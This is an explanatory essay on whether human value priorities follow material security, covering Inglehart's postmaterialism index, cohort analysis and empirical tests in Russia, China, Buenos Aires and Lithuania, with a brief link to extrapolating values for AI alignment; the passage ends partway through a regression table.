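# Do Human Values Change with Material Security, and Can They Be Extrapolated for AI?

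## What value priorities are and how surveys measure them

Research on value change studies which goals people put first, how those priorities differ between generations and societies, and why. Its best-known theory, which the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart put forward in 1971, ties the differences to material security, meaning how far a person can take survival, income and physical safety for granted. The theory combines a scarcity hypothesis, that people give highest priority to needs in short supply, with a formative-years hypothesis, that basic priorities mainly reflect conditions before adulthood and change little afterwards. If either is right, present or past conditions helped to produce the priorities that a survey records today, and it is unclear how much we can learn from them about what the same people, or their grandchildren, would put first under other conditions.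 This problem affects both sociologists' forecasts and some proposals for aligning advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with human aims. Those proposals would start from the values people hold now and work out what those people would want under better conditions.

### Values, priorities, attitudes and preferences

Most survey work on values draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values* (2022), he describes values as emotionally charged beliefs about desirable goals. They apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ordered by importance.

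Suppose a bookkeeper named Lena is looking for work. She thinks a secure income and interesting work are both worth having, and these are two of her values. She puts the secure income first, which is a value priority, the rank or weight a person gives one broad goal against others. Her disapproval of her city's plan to move its staff onto short contracts is an attitude, an evaluation of a particular object, action or situation. She would rather have a permanent post at an insurance company than a one-year post at a theatre. This is a preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y".

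A person's preferences among particular options can change while their priorities among broad goals stay the same. For example, if the theatre made its post permanent, Lena might take it and still rank a secure income first. If she instead accepted the one-year post after inheriting a house, she might now rank security lower, or she might rank it as high as before but no longer need a permanent contract to have it. Her choice alone doesn't show which, and the same ambiguity arises when whole populations grow richer.

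### The postmaterialism index

Inglehart wanted a measure of priority rather than of approval. In early 1970 polling institutes in Britain, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and Italy asked national samples to choose the two most desirable things from a list of four. The list, as printed by Inglehart, in *The Silent Revolution in Europe*, the 1971 article that launched the theory, ran:

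- Maintaining order in the nation
- Giving the people more say in important political decisions
- Fighting rising prices
- Protecting freedom of speech

He took order and prices to indicate a concern with economic and physical security, and the other two to indicate a concern with self-expression. People who choose order and prices are materialists, people who choose more say and free speech are postmaterialists, and everyone else is mixed. (The 1971 article has "acquisitive" and "post-bourgeois" for the two pure types.) Three imaginary respondents would score as follows:

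| Respondent | First choice | Second choice | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Order | Rising prices | Materialist |
| Boris | Free speech | Rising prices | Mixed |
| Chloe | More say | Free speech | Postmaterialist |

The order of a respondent's two choices does not affect their class. Four items make six possible pairs, of which one is materialist, one postmaterialist and four mixed. If respondents chose at random, a third would therefore be classed as materialist or postmaterialist. In 1970 the actual share ranged from 44% in Britain to 53% in West Germany. Respondents' value class was also related to their attitudes. Averaged over the six countries, 71% of postmaterialists approved of the recent student demonstrations, compared with 16% of materialists.

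The survey makes people choose among the four goals because most people in the 1970 samples favoured all of them. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, recounts a later dispute about whether people should rate each goal separately instead. He answered that people then rate nearly everything highly, and differences in priority emerge only when they have to rank the goals. But ranking doesn't record how strongly people care, so someone who cares passionately about all four goals and someone who barely cares about any can give identical answers.

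Researchers usually describe a group by its percentage difference index, which is the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists and runs from -100 to +100. If a group of ten people has five materialists, three mixed and two postmaterialists, its index is 20 - 50 = -30. A group with three materialists, seven mixed and no postmaterialists also scores -30, so the index doesn't show how many people are mixed. The 1970 percentages give -13 for the Netherlands, -28 for Britain and -33 for West Germany. Some of Inglehart's charts instead use a mean score, counting a materialist as 1, mixed as 2 and a postmaterialist as 3. This gives the same information as the index, with -30 equivalent to a mean of 1.7.

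The treatment of missing answers and the wording of the question can both change the result. The original data files of the Eurobarometer, the European Community's regular opinion survey, count people with missing answers as mixed, according to GESIS's guide *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)*. Adding two such people to the ten above raises the index from -30 to -25, though nobody has changed their mind. The question has also varied. In most years interviewers asked about the country's goals for the next ten or fifteen years, but in 2003 they asked about priorities for "any authority", and in 2010 they offered only two options: freedom of speech and human rights, or the fight against crime and terrorism. A trend line through those years would mix changes in the answers with changes in the question. More fundamentally, critics question whether answers about national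 goals reveal personal values at all or mostly a reaction to current prices.

### Other scales

A longer version of the index has twelve items. It adds economic growth, strong defence forces, a stable economy and the fight against crime on the materialist side; and more say at work and in the community, more beautiful cities and countryside, a less impersonal society, and a society in which ideas count more than money on the postmaterialist side. In some surveys, respondents chose within each group of four and then picked the most and least important of all twelve. This version still ranks national goals, but it depends less on any one of them. That matters when inflation is high, because more people then choose "fighting rising prices".

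The survival versus self-expression dimension places societies on a line rather than ranking a person's goals. Inglehart and his colleague Wayne Baker took each society's average answers to many questions and used factor analysis to look for the few dimensions that account for most of the differences between societies. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and chiefly concerns religion, authority and national pride. The other is survival versus self-expression. It correlates with the postmaterialism index at 0.87, but it also correlates with many items that are not priorities. Societies near the survival end have more people who are dissatisfied with life (0.84), would never sign a petition (0.80), are not very happy (0.79) and think one must be careful about trusting others (0.56). A society could therefore move along the dimension because its people became happier, even if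 their order of priorities stayed the same.

The political scientist Christian Welzel revised this dimension into a scale of emancipative values, which measures how strongly people and societies support freedom of choice and equality of opportunity. It covers in particular personal autonomy, freedom of lifestyle, gender equality and the people's voice in public affairs. Inglehart's factor analysis forced its two dimensions to be uncorrelated. Welzel dropped that restriction, and in his data societies that score high on emancipative values also tend to score high on secular ones.

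Schwartz instead distinguishes ten basic personal values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. One axis runs from openness to change to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other runs from self-enhancement to concern for others. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) builds on this theory. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and rate how much that person resembles them. To turn these ratings into priorities, GESIS recommends subtracting each respondent's average across all the items. If Lena scores security at 5.5 and averages 4.5 overall, her centred score is +1.0. A colleague who also scores security at 5.5 but averages 5.5 gets zero, because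 he rates security no higher than his average. This method keeps some of the information about intensity that a forced choice loses, and it measures personal goals rather than goals for the country.

### Age, survey year and birth year

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) reports a large gap between old and young in the 1970 surveys. Among people aged 65 and over in the six countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1, while among the youngest adults postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists. A gap like this can have several causes. A life-cycle effect is a difference due to a person's age, a period effect is due to conditions at the time of the survey, such as inflation that worries everybody, and a cohort effect is due to when a person was born.

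If people become more materialist as they age, the young of 1970 would end up as materialist as their grandparents, and the values of the society as a whole would not change. If the gap between young and old is instead a lasting difference between generations, the society's average values shift as older people die and younger ones enter adulthood, which is called cohort replacement.

One might hope to settle it by surveying the same generations again. The trouble is that age equals survey year minus birth year, so any two of the three fix the third. Here are invented index scores for two generations in two surveys:

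| | Born 1920 | Born 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1970 | -30 (aged 50) | 0 (aged 20) |
| Survey of 2000 | -30 (aged 80) | 0 (aged 50) |

Neither generation's score has changed in thirty years. Two explanations fit this equally well. The more natural one is a pure cohort effect, in which each later year of birth adds one point and neither ageing nor the passing of time has any effect. In the other, each year of age takes away one point, each calendar year adds one point for everybody, and birth year has no effect. Over thirty years, a person would then lose 30 points from ageing and gain 30 from the calendar-year effect, leaving their score unchanged.

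The algebra is short. Let *a*, *p* and *c* be the points that one more year of age, one later survey year and one later birth year each add:

score = constant + *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Putting survey year minus birth year in place of age gives:

score = constant + (*a* + *p*) × survey year + (*c* - *a*) × birth year

The data determine only the sum *a* + *p* and the difference *c* - *a*. In the table, the sum is 0 and the difference is 1. Both the cohort reading (*a* = 0, *p* = 0, *c* = 1) and its rival (*a* = -1, *p* = 1, *c* = 0) fit these values. More surveys do not help separate steady trends of this kind, but they do help with bends and jumps, such as a dip in one bad year that affects all ages and then disappears.

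The two readings lead to different predictions once conditions change. If whatever was raising everyone's score stops in 2000, people born in 1950 fall to -30 by age 80 under the rival reading but stay at 0 under the cohort reading.

Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the table. Inglehart assumes that period effects cancel out in the long run, since recessions push every generation towards materialism and recoveries bring it back. If so, the roughly level lines he finds for each generation between 1970 and 2006 rule out a substantial ageing effect. The assumption is reasonable for booms and slumps but weaker for anything that moves in one direction for decades. Inflation, which he finds the index tracks closely, was far lower in Western Europe around 2000 than in the mid-1970s, and such a long decline could have hidden some of the effect of ageing. Inglehart also argues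 from a comparison between countries. On the broader survival versus self-expression scale, poor societies without much economic growth show no comparable gap between young and old. This is evidence against the idea that people everywhere become more concerned with security as they age, but it doesn't rule out that they do so only in rich societies.

### Two senses of extrapolation

Forecasting extrapolation means predicting which values people will actually hold later. In his 1971 article, Inglehart compares it to predicting the number of 21-year-olds in ten years from the number of children today. This works if each generation keeps the trait being measured. In his 2008 article, he predicts that the deaths of the remaining pre-war generations would push Western Europe further towards postmaterialism for about two decades, and that the shift would then stop unless security began to rise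 again. Later surveys can show that such a forecast was wrong.

Idealizing extrapolation means working out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better or had developed further. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very advanced AI should aim at. Later surveys cannot check idealizing extrapolation in the same way, because respondents will be older or richer but not necessarily better informed or clearer in their thinking.

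Forecasting and idealizing can easily give different results for Lena. A forecaster who expects her to spend ten years in insecure jobs may predict that she will rank a secure income even higher than she does now. Someone who idealizes her values asks how she would rank it after learning what secure and insecure work are like and having time to think. There may not be one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection can fill in exactly one way, gaps it can fill in several ways, and gaps it cannot fill.

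Treating a forecast of people's values as an account of what they would value on reflection means endorsing whatever values are coming. If a long depression were about to make a whole continent materialist, a forecast of that change would be correct, but it would be no evidence that people would want the change on reflection. The opposite mistake is to conclude that well-informed people would put freedom first and then plan for a public that does, when nothing is moving the actual public that way. Inglehart's data are evidence about how priorities change when security rises. Inferring what people would want under ideal conditions requires a further premise, that secure people are better judges of what matters than insecure ones, and counting postmaterialists does not help decide whether that is true. One reason to accept the premise is that fear narrows attention, and one reason to doubt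 it is that a person who has never been hungry may underrate food.

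## Whether priorities follow present material security

### The scarcity hypothesis

Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis concerns which needs people put first. He assumes that virtually everyone wants freedom and autonomy, but expects people to give priority to food, income and physical safety when these are scarce. He expects them to become more likely to emphasise belonging, esteem, and aesthetic and intellectual satisfaction after a long period of prosperity, and less likely to do so after a lasting economic decline.

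He compares this to diminishing marginal utility, the economic principle that one more unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty of it. A small calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose Lena's well-being depends on her security *s* and her freedom *f*, in arbitrary units:

well-being = ln *s* + ln *f*

A little more security then adds about 1/*s* per unit, and a little more freedom about 1/*f*. If *s* = 1 and *f* = 4, security is worth 1 per unit and freedom 0.25, so she puts security first. If her security later rises to 8 and her freedom stays at 4, security is worth 0.125 per unit and freedom still 0.25, so she puts freedom first. Her priorities have reversed, although the formula, which one could equally call her values, has not changed.

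In the formula, Lena's priorities change as soon as her circumstances do. Inglehart expects adults' priorities to change much less, because of his formative-years hypothesis. In *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, Duch and Taylor (1993) used regressions to address the separate dispute over how much current conditions matter compared with early ones. But the scarcity hypothesis has little bearing on present conditions unless adults respond to them at least somewhat.

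The *s* in the formula stands for how secure people feel, which is what matters for Inglehart. He treats income per head as one of the best available indicators of that feeling. Welfare institutions and the general sense of security in a society also affect it. Inglehart (2016), in *After Postmaterialism*, a comment on a critical article of the same name, adds security from violence and disease. Lena could therefore feel less secure on an unchanged salary if her government abolished unemployment benefit, or more secure if a hostile neighbouring country withdrew its troops from the border.

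### Rich and poor countries compared

Richer countries have more postmaterialists. Inglehart finds a correlation of .64 between a country's mean score on the postmaterialism index and its gross national product (GNP) per head across the countries in the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in each country. Materialists outnumber postmaterialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while postmaterialists outnumber materialists by 2 to 1 in the United States and 5 to 1 in Sweden.

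A correlation of .64 means that GNP per head accounts for about 41% of the variation between countries (.64 squared), leaving more than half to other factors. The ratios are also easy to misread, because they become very large when one group is tiny. A country with 55% materialists and 1% postmaterialists has a ratio of 55 to 1, while one with 56% and 2% has a ratio of 28 to 1. Both score -54 on the percentage difference index, so a ratio twice as large need not mean any difference in the balance of values. The contrast between Pakistan and Sweden is far too big for this effect to explain, but the effect may explain the contrast between Pakistan and Russia.

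Comparing countries at one time also can't show why their values differ. Rich countries tend to have more schooling and longer experience of democracy, and either could affect people's priorities. The values might have helped to produce the wealth. Most countries that are rich today were already fairly rich when their middle-aged citizens were children, so the comparison can't separate the effect of present security from that of security in childhood. Inglehart's chart uses GNP per head in 1995 to predict values in later surveys, because he expects a long delay between economic development and value change, so it isn't designed to measure the effect of present income.

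A pattern between countries also need not hold between people within a country. Richer countries could have more postmaterialists even if, within each country, the rich were more materialist than the poor. Russia may be an example. In *After Postmaterialism*, the article Inglehart was replying to, Brym (2016) cites survey researchers who found that urban, well-educated and well-off Russians were the least postmaterialist in the country. Under the scarcity hypothesis alone, they should have been the most postmaterialist.

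### Whether any result could refute the hypothesis

Abramson's *Critiques and Counter-Critiques of the Postmaterialism Thesis* summarises 48 critiques of the theory published between 1973 and 2007, along with 18 replies by Inglehart and his colleagues. One objection is that the appeal to felt security makes the theory impossible to refute unless someone measures felt security separately. Without that measurement, a defender can always say that people who became more materialist as their country grew richer must have felt less secure, or that people in a poor country with many postmaterialists must have felt safe.

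Critics made this objection about the former Soviet bloc, where postmaterialism seemed too high for societies with such low living standards. Inglehart replied that communist governments guaranteed jobs and kept necessities cheap, so people could feel secure without being rich. The reply is reasonable because welfare institutions were already part of his account of security. It can also be tested, because it predicts that postmaterialism should have fallen when the guarantees ended. Brym agrees that postmaterialism in Russia fell most sharply immediately after communism collapsed. But the share of postmaterialists there fell by less than one percentage point over the next quarter-century, to about 2%. So few Russians were postmaterialists to begin with that the prediction had little chance of failing.

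A better test would define security in advance. Researchers could, for example, combine unemployment, the cost of food and rent, and the murder rate in fixed proportions, or ask people how much they worry about losing their livelihood. If they choose which kind of insecurity matters after seeing the survey results, they can explain almost any change in values.

### China, Russia and the United States

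Brym, a sociologist, tested the theory by comparing the percentage of postmaterialists on the four-item index in the United States, China and Russia across waves of the World Values Survey between 1989 and 2014. The percentage fell by more than 8 points in the United States, to 17%, and by more than 10 points in China, to 3%. The largest fall in each of these two countries came while its economy was growing, between 1999 and 2005 in the United States and between 1990 and 1995 in China. In Russia the percentage barely moved during the oil boom of 2006 to 2012. Brym concluded that several years of rapid growth often coincide with a sharp decline in postmaterialism.

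His Russian case depends on how much richer Russians became. Brym writes that income per head rose by 999% between 1999 and 2013, and by 103% in real terms between 2006 and 2012. Inglehart answered with World Bank figures in constant 2005 dollars:

| Year | Real income per head in Russia |
|---|---|
| 1989 | $5,883 |
| 1998 | $3,282 |
| 1999 | $3,504 |
| 2006 | $5,776 |
| 2012 | $6,845 |
| 2013 | $6,922 |
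| 2015 | $6,487 |

On these figures, income rose by 98% between 1999 and 2013 and by 19% between 2006 and 2012. Brym's much larger numbers probably come from a series in current dollars, in which inflation and exchange-rate movements look like growth. Russians lost 44% of their real income between 1989 and 1998, and by 2015 they were only 10% better off than in 1989. Inglehart adds that, meanwhile, crime rose, male life expectancy fell, social services broke down and inequality rose steeply. Russia is therefore a poor example of rising security without postmaterialism.

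In discussing China, Inglehart distinguishes the level of security from the rate of economic growth. Until a few decades ago most Chinese lived just above subsistence, and at least 30 million starved after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed industrialisation campaign. Inglehart argues that young people need a high level of security to grow up taking survival for granted, and that fast growth from a low level doesn't provide it. He expects a negative correlation between recent growth and postmaterialism across countries, since poor countries have lately grown faster than rich ones.

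This explains why China has few postmaterialists, but not why their share fell from over 13% to 3%. The fall is consistent with Inglehart's 2008 claim that India and China were in a phase of rising materialism typical of early industrialisation. But the scarcity hypothesis alone does not explain why people would become more materialist as they escape poverty. Inflation may account for some of the fall, since it was high in China in the early 1990s and one of the four items is about rising prices.

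Inglehart's main objection is that Brym expects values to change immediately after economic growth, when the theory says they change mostly as generations replace one another. That delay explains why ten years of growth wouldn't make China's values resemble Sweden's, but not why postmaterialism fell in China and the United States during their booms. Inglehart also expects period effects, so the booms should have raised postmaterialism at least for a while.

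He explains the United States differently, arguing that most Americans didn't share in the boom. Virtually all the gains went to the richest 1%, while median incomes stagnated. He also accepts Brym's point that Americans felt threatened from abroad. In a 2013 poll that Brym cites, 53% thought their country was less powerful than it had been ten years earlier. Brym himself blames the spread of materialism on insecurity caused by growing inequality and rivalry between the great powers. Both men therefore think insecurity makes people more materialist, and they disagree largely about whether average income is a good guide to insecurity. On the American evidence it isn't, so predicting priorities from prosperity also requires knowing who receives the money and how safe people feel.

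Brym also tested the theory within China, using the answers of 10,151 people to the 2006 Chinese General Social Survey. He built a self-expression scale from three questions: whether foreign films, music and books harm Chinese culture, whether democratisation is unnecessary while the economy grows, and whether obeying the government is always right. By his count, six of twelve predictors behaved as the theory requires. He likens this to a 50-50 chance, but that is unfair to the theory, because a predictor with no real relation to the scale would show a statistically significant effect in the expected direction only about one time in forty. However, one of the six, education, has a coefficient of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.006, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

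Household income and the average income of a respondent's province were the predictors closest to present material security. Neither had a detectable effect in Brym's study, although median household income in the poorest areas was only a fifth of that in the richest. Inglehart objects that Brym never established whether his questions measure basic values or only attitudes. The objection has some force, because a secure person might put freedom first and still think that Hollywood is bad for Chinese culture.

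Other work on China is just as divided. Chen (2021), in *Is a silent revolution in the making in China*, describes two groups of analysts. One finds that development leads people to seek autonomy and criticise authoritarian rule, while the other finds that it increases support for the regime, particularly in the middle class. In a later study, Zhang and Brym suggest that growing inequality can make lower-status people more liberal because they see it as a threat, while those who gain most from growth may prefer traditional values. If so, insecurity can sometimes have the opposite effect from what Inglehart expects, because people who feel threatened by the existing order may want more say in it.

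### Land titles in Buenos Aires

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of security. An ideal experiment would make some people more secure, leave similar people as they were, and compare the two groups' values. A land dispute on the outskirts of Buenos Aires created conditions close to these.

*Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) studies about 1,800 families who in 1981 occupied wasteland that they thought belonged to the state but that belonged to thirteen private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to expropriate the owners and give the squatters the land. Eight owners accepted compensation, and five went to court, one of whom later settled. Families on the surrendered land received legal titles between 1989 and 1998, while their neighbours on the disputed land still had none in 2003. The families could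 not have known when they arrived which owners would sue, so whether they later got a title was largely a matter of luck.

The researchers surveyed a random sample of plots in early 2003 and analysed the 313 households whose first member had arrived before the end of 1985. Of these, 191 had titles and 122 did not. Some families had missed the chance to register a title, perhaps because they were less organised or had moved away. To avoid bias from this, the researchers used whether the owner had surrendered the land to estimate the effect of a title. The simplest version of this method divides the gap in answers between surrendered and disputed land by the gap in the share of families with titles. About 88% of the plots on surrendered land had titles and none on disputed land did, so a gap of 10 points in the answers would imply an effect of about 11 points.

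The survey asked about four beliefs, and a polling firm put the same questions to 546 other residents of greater Buenos Aires:

| Belief | Squatters without title | Squatters with title | Other residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One can succeed on one's own | 32.2% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| People who work hard end up better off | 73.7% | 78.5% | 72.6% |
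| One can trust other people | 29.5% | 41.3% | 47.6% |

The differences on succeeding alone and on money are statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference on trust is significant only at the 10% level, and the one on hard work isn't significant. With one point for each "pro-market" answer, squatters with titles averaged 2.30 out of 4 and those without averaged 1.84. The 2007 version of Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky's *The Formation of Beliefs* reports an index 20% higher for titled squatters than for untitled ones.

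So people who became more secure in their homes were more likely to think money important for happiness. This doesn't necessarily contradict the scarcity hypothesis, although it seems to, because whether money makes people happy is a question about how the world works. Someone can believe that it does and still put freedom of speech ahead of fighting inflation. Di Tella and colleagues also asked about values, meaning how things ought to be, such as whether a more efficient bricklayer should earn more than one with a larger family to support, and whether a family may occupy land that its owner isn't using. They found no effect of having a land title on the answers.

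The null result for the bricklayer question is imprecise. The estimated effect is about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 6.4 points, so the data are compatible with effects from roughly -11 to +14 points. The combined index of values is more informative, with an estimated effect of -0.01 and a 95% range of about -0.29 to 0.27. The effect on the index of beliefs is 0.53, so titles evidently changed these beliefs more than these values. These results don't show whether titles changed priorities, since none of the questions asked people to rank security against freedom.

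The researchers suggest that people adopt beliefs that suit their situation. Squatters who didn't get a title have a reason to tell themselves that money matters little, because this makes the loss easier to bear. If this tendency also affects priorities, it works against the scarcity hypothesis, because people would play down what they can't get, whereas Inglehart expects them to put it first. Each could be true of different goods, since it is easier to persuade oneself that a house deed doesn't matter than that food doesn't.

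### Personal values in Lithuania after the financial crisis

Lithuania offers a test with a direct measure of personal values, though without a comparison group. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 hit the country hard, with unemployment at 17.8% in 2010 and peaking that year at 35% among people aged 15 to 24. *Between Past and Present* (Mockaitis, Kumpikaitė-Valiūnienė and colleagues, 2025) tracks the values in Schwartz's model there from 2010 to 2020, using six waves of the European Social Survey with 11,199 respondents. Each wave interviewed new people, so the study compares groups rather than following individuals.

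Values in Lithuania showed period effects on all four of Schwartz's broad dimensions, which suggests that adults' values do respond to what is happening around them. The direction of the change is harder to reconcile with the scarcity hypothesis. Over the decade, the generation born since 1990 became more attached to conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) and less open to change, in contrast to older generations. It also became more concerned with others and less with its own success. Youth unemployment had peaked in 2010, so one might have expected young Lithuanians to care less about security as jobs returned.

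Mockaitis and colleagues point to other disruptions. Lithuania lost an estimated 24% of its population between 1990 and 2020, largely through emigration, adopted the euro in 2015 and faced the pandemic in 2020. These could well have made young people feel insecure, but the fall in unemployment could have been used to explain the opposite result. Ageing may also have played a part. The youngest generation was between 15 and 20 years old in the first survey and up to 30 in the last, and people usually become less open to change as they get older. The researchers tried to separate the effects of age, survey year and birth cohort by comparing people of the same age in different years and by using four broad political generations instead of exact birth years. Because age and survey year together determine birth year, this works only by assuming that everyone within a generation shares the same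 cohort effect. Conservation values also include tradition and conformity, so an overall rise in them doesn't necessarily mean that people valued security more.

### Whether changed values came before growth

All these studies treat material conditions as the cause and values as the effect, but the reverse is also possible. A society that tolerates divorce and lets women choose their work brings more people into the economy and may grow richer as a result. If so, the effect of values on wealth would explain some of the correlation between them.

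Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, tried to find out which came first. Nobody ran international values surveys in 1910, so they reconstructed the past from surveys carried out between 1990 and 2014 in 109 countries. They treated the answers of people born in a given decade as a record of that decade. From the answers they extracted a measure of secularisation, based on how little religion matters in people's lives, and a measure of tolerance of such things as homosexuality, abortion and divorce. They then compared each country's series with its historical gross domestic product (GDP) per head, using two regressions. Leaving out the terms for country and cultural heritage, these were:

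secularisation now = *a* × secularisation earlier + *b* × GDP earlier

GDP now = *c* × GDP earlier + *d* × secularisation earlier

*b* should be positive if growth makes people secular, and *d* should be positive if secularisation comes before growth. With a gap of twenty years, Ruck and colleagues estimated *b* at -0.02 and *d* at 0.28, each with a standard error of 0.03. An increase of one standard deviation in secularisation was associated with GDP per head $2,800 higher twenty years later, in 1990 dollars. When they added tolerance to the regression for *d*, tolerance predicted growth (0.32) and secularisation no longer did (0.01). They conclude that economic growth did not cause secularisation, but leave open whether secularisation caused growth, because something else may have caused both.

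The dating of the values is a weak point. If people born in the 1950s became secular as young adults because of the prosperity of the 1960s and 1970s, the reconstruction would still record their secularism under the 1950s, before the prosperity that caused it. A regression with a twenty-year gap could then find that secularisation predicts growth even if all the causation ran the other way. The researchers report that their result doesn't depend on the age at which they count a generation as economically active, which partly answers this worry. They also found no evidence, in 91% of the countries tested, that a generation's secularisation changed from one survey to the next. But those surveys cover only about 25 years of a hundred-year series. For the rest, the method assumes that people keep the values of their youth, which is Inglehart's own formative-years hypothesis.

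The importance people place on religion is also different from how they rank security against freedom. Tolerance is closer to the subject of the scarcity hypothesis, since never accepting homosexuality correlates at .78 with the survival end of Inglehart's survival versus self-expression dimension. The main regressions on tolerance test only whether it predicts later growth, not whether growth predicts later tolerance. They provide some evidence that tolerance helps countries become rich, but no evidence against the possibility that becoming rich also makes people more tolerant.

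## Whether conditions in youth fix priorities for life

### Two claims in one hypothesis

Inglehart's formative-years hypothesis holds that growing up in scarcity gives people different priorities in adulthood than growing up in security does, and that these priorities persist when their circumstances change. In his 1971 article, Inglehart illustrates both claims with a miser who knew hardship as a child and goes on hoarding long after he has enough.

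Early material conditions may shape people's priorities, and those priorities may last for life, but either claim could be true without the other. Suppose Lena grew up in a comfortable home and her friend Marek in a poor one, and at 20 she puts freedom first and he puts security first. If twenty years of similar jobs and incomes then give them the same priorities, their early conditions influenced them, but not permanently. Or both might keep their priorities for life, but have them because of what their teachers taught them, not because of their parents' income.

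Inglehart argued only that people's values become less likely to change after they reach adulthood, and in 1971 he called the idea that adults' values can't change ridiculous. Some critics attack a stronger claim. Duch and Taylor, for example, reject the notion that early economic conditions "irrevocably" shape people's values. Evidence that adults sometimes change their priorities refutes that stronger claim but not Inglehart's.

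### The age gap in 1970

The age gap in the 1970 surveys was large in all six countries. This table shows the percentage difference index for the youngest and oldest respondents, calculated from the percentages in Inglehart's 1971 article. The last column shows how much more common schooling beyond the primary level was among the young than among the old.

| Country | Index, ages 16-24 | Index, 65 and over | Age gap in points | Schooling gap in points |
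|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +10 | -50 | 60 | 56 |
| West Germany | +2 | -54 | 56 | 25 |
| Belgium | +7 | -43 | 50 | 70 |
| Netherlands | +9 | -39 | 48 | 62 |
| France | -1 | -48 | 47 | 47 |
| Britain | -11 | -45 | 34 | 34 |

Inglehart's 2008 article gives a ratio of more than 12 materialists to 1 postmaterialist among people aged 65 and over, while his 1971 article gives more than 15 to 1. Such ratios are unreliable because only 2% to 5% of the oldest group are postmaterialists. The simple average of the index across the six countries rises from about -47 among the oldest to +3 among the youngest.

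Inglehart argued that the differences between countries matched their economic history. Britain was the richest of the six before the Second World War, when Italy's income per head was only 27% of Britain's. After the war, Britain's economy grew about half as fast as the average of the others, and West Germany's and Italy's grew fastest. If conditions in youth have a lasting effect on priorities, the gap between old and young should be smallest in Britain and largest in Italy and West Germany, and the table shows that it is. Ageing alone would not predict this pattern, because Italians and Britons age at the same rate.

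Two of Inglehart's other predictions had weaker support. He expected young Italians to be less postmaterialist than young Britons, since Italy was still slightly poorer in 1970, but 28% of young Italians were postmaterialists, compared with 14% of young Britons. He also expected older Britons to be the most postmaterialist of their age group, and counted this as confirmed. But 8% of Britons aged 55 to 64 were postmaterialists, the same as in Belgium and only one point more than in Italy and the Netherlands. With 331 Britons in that age group, the standard error of the British figure is about 1.5 points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Duch and Taylor criticize Inglehart more generally for drawing conclusions from small differences without testing their significance.

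A similar gap between young and old appeared before the student protests of 1968, so the protests alone don't explain it. In 1962 a West German polling institute asked people which of four freedoms mattered most to them, and the two leading answers were freedom of speech and freedom from want. Among people aged 16 to 25, 58% chose freedom of speech, compared with 34% of those over 65. This question differs from the one in the postmaterialism index, but both make people choose between liberty and material needs.

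### The same generations up to 2006

Testing whether the effect of conditions in youth lasts requires surveys from more than one year. In his 2008 article, Inglehart pooled surveys from the six countries and followed each generation for as long as enough of its members were alive. The oldest group was born between 1886 and 1905 and the youngest between 1976 and 1985. Their values shifted temporarily with inflation, but over 35 years he found no overall tendency for the generations to become more materialist as they aged. Most were slightly more postmaterialist at the end than at the start.

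This is good evidence that people don't generally become materialists as they grow old, assuming that period effects cancel out. But deaths could hide some movement towards materialism, particularly in the oldest groups. Richer and better-educated people tend to live longer and are more often postmaterialists, so the survivors of a generation may be more postmaterialist than its members were on average thirty years earlier.

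The younger generations offer another test of whether early conditions have lasting effects. People born between 1956 and 1965 were more postmaterialist than those born in the decade before, but the trend then stopped. In 2006 all four post-war generations had an index of about +5, and the two youngest were slightly less postmaterialist than the two before them. Inglehart explains this by noting that security stopped rising for most young Western Europeans from the 1980s, because of youth unemployment, growing inequality and welfare cuts. His theory does predict that differences between generations disappear when each grows up about as secure as the last, but he gave this explanation after seeing the result and without a separate measure of how secure people felt.

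### Conditions at 11 against conditions at the survey

None of this evidence directly compares early conditions with other influences on the same people. Russell Dalton tried to make this comparison in *Was There a Revolution?* (1977), using a 1973 survey of several Western European countries. He divided respondents into generations and matched each generation to its country's gross domestic product per head when its members were aged 8 to 12. Early prosperity predicted postmaterialism better than age, education or social status did. The relationship was strongest for prosperity at age 10, with a partial correlation of .40 after allowing for the other predictors. This supports Inglehart, but Dalton's analysis did not include economic conditions at the time of the survey.

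Duch and Taylor tested current conditions alongside early ones, using Eurobarometer surveys from France, Belgium, the Netherlands, West Germany, Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Britain between 1973 and 1984. For each respondent they recorded the country's real GNP per head and inflation when the respondent was about 11 and again at the time of the survey. They had tried every age from 8 to 22 and chose the one at which conditions best predicted the answers, a choice that favours Inglehart's theory.

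One regression covers 13,039 individuals and another covers 290 cohort averages. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show by how many standard deviations postmaterialism differs when a predictor is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

| Predictor | Individuals | Cohort averages |
|---|---|---|
| Education | .30 | .10 |
| Inflation at the survey | -.16 | -.47 |
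| Age | -.07 | -.37 |
| GNP per head at the survey | .05 | .08 |
| GNP per head in youth | -.03 | .09 |
| Inflation in youth | .00 | .04 |

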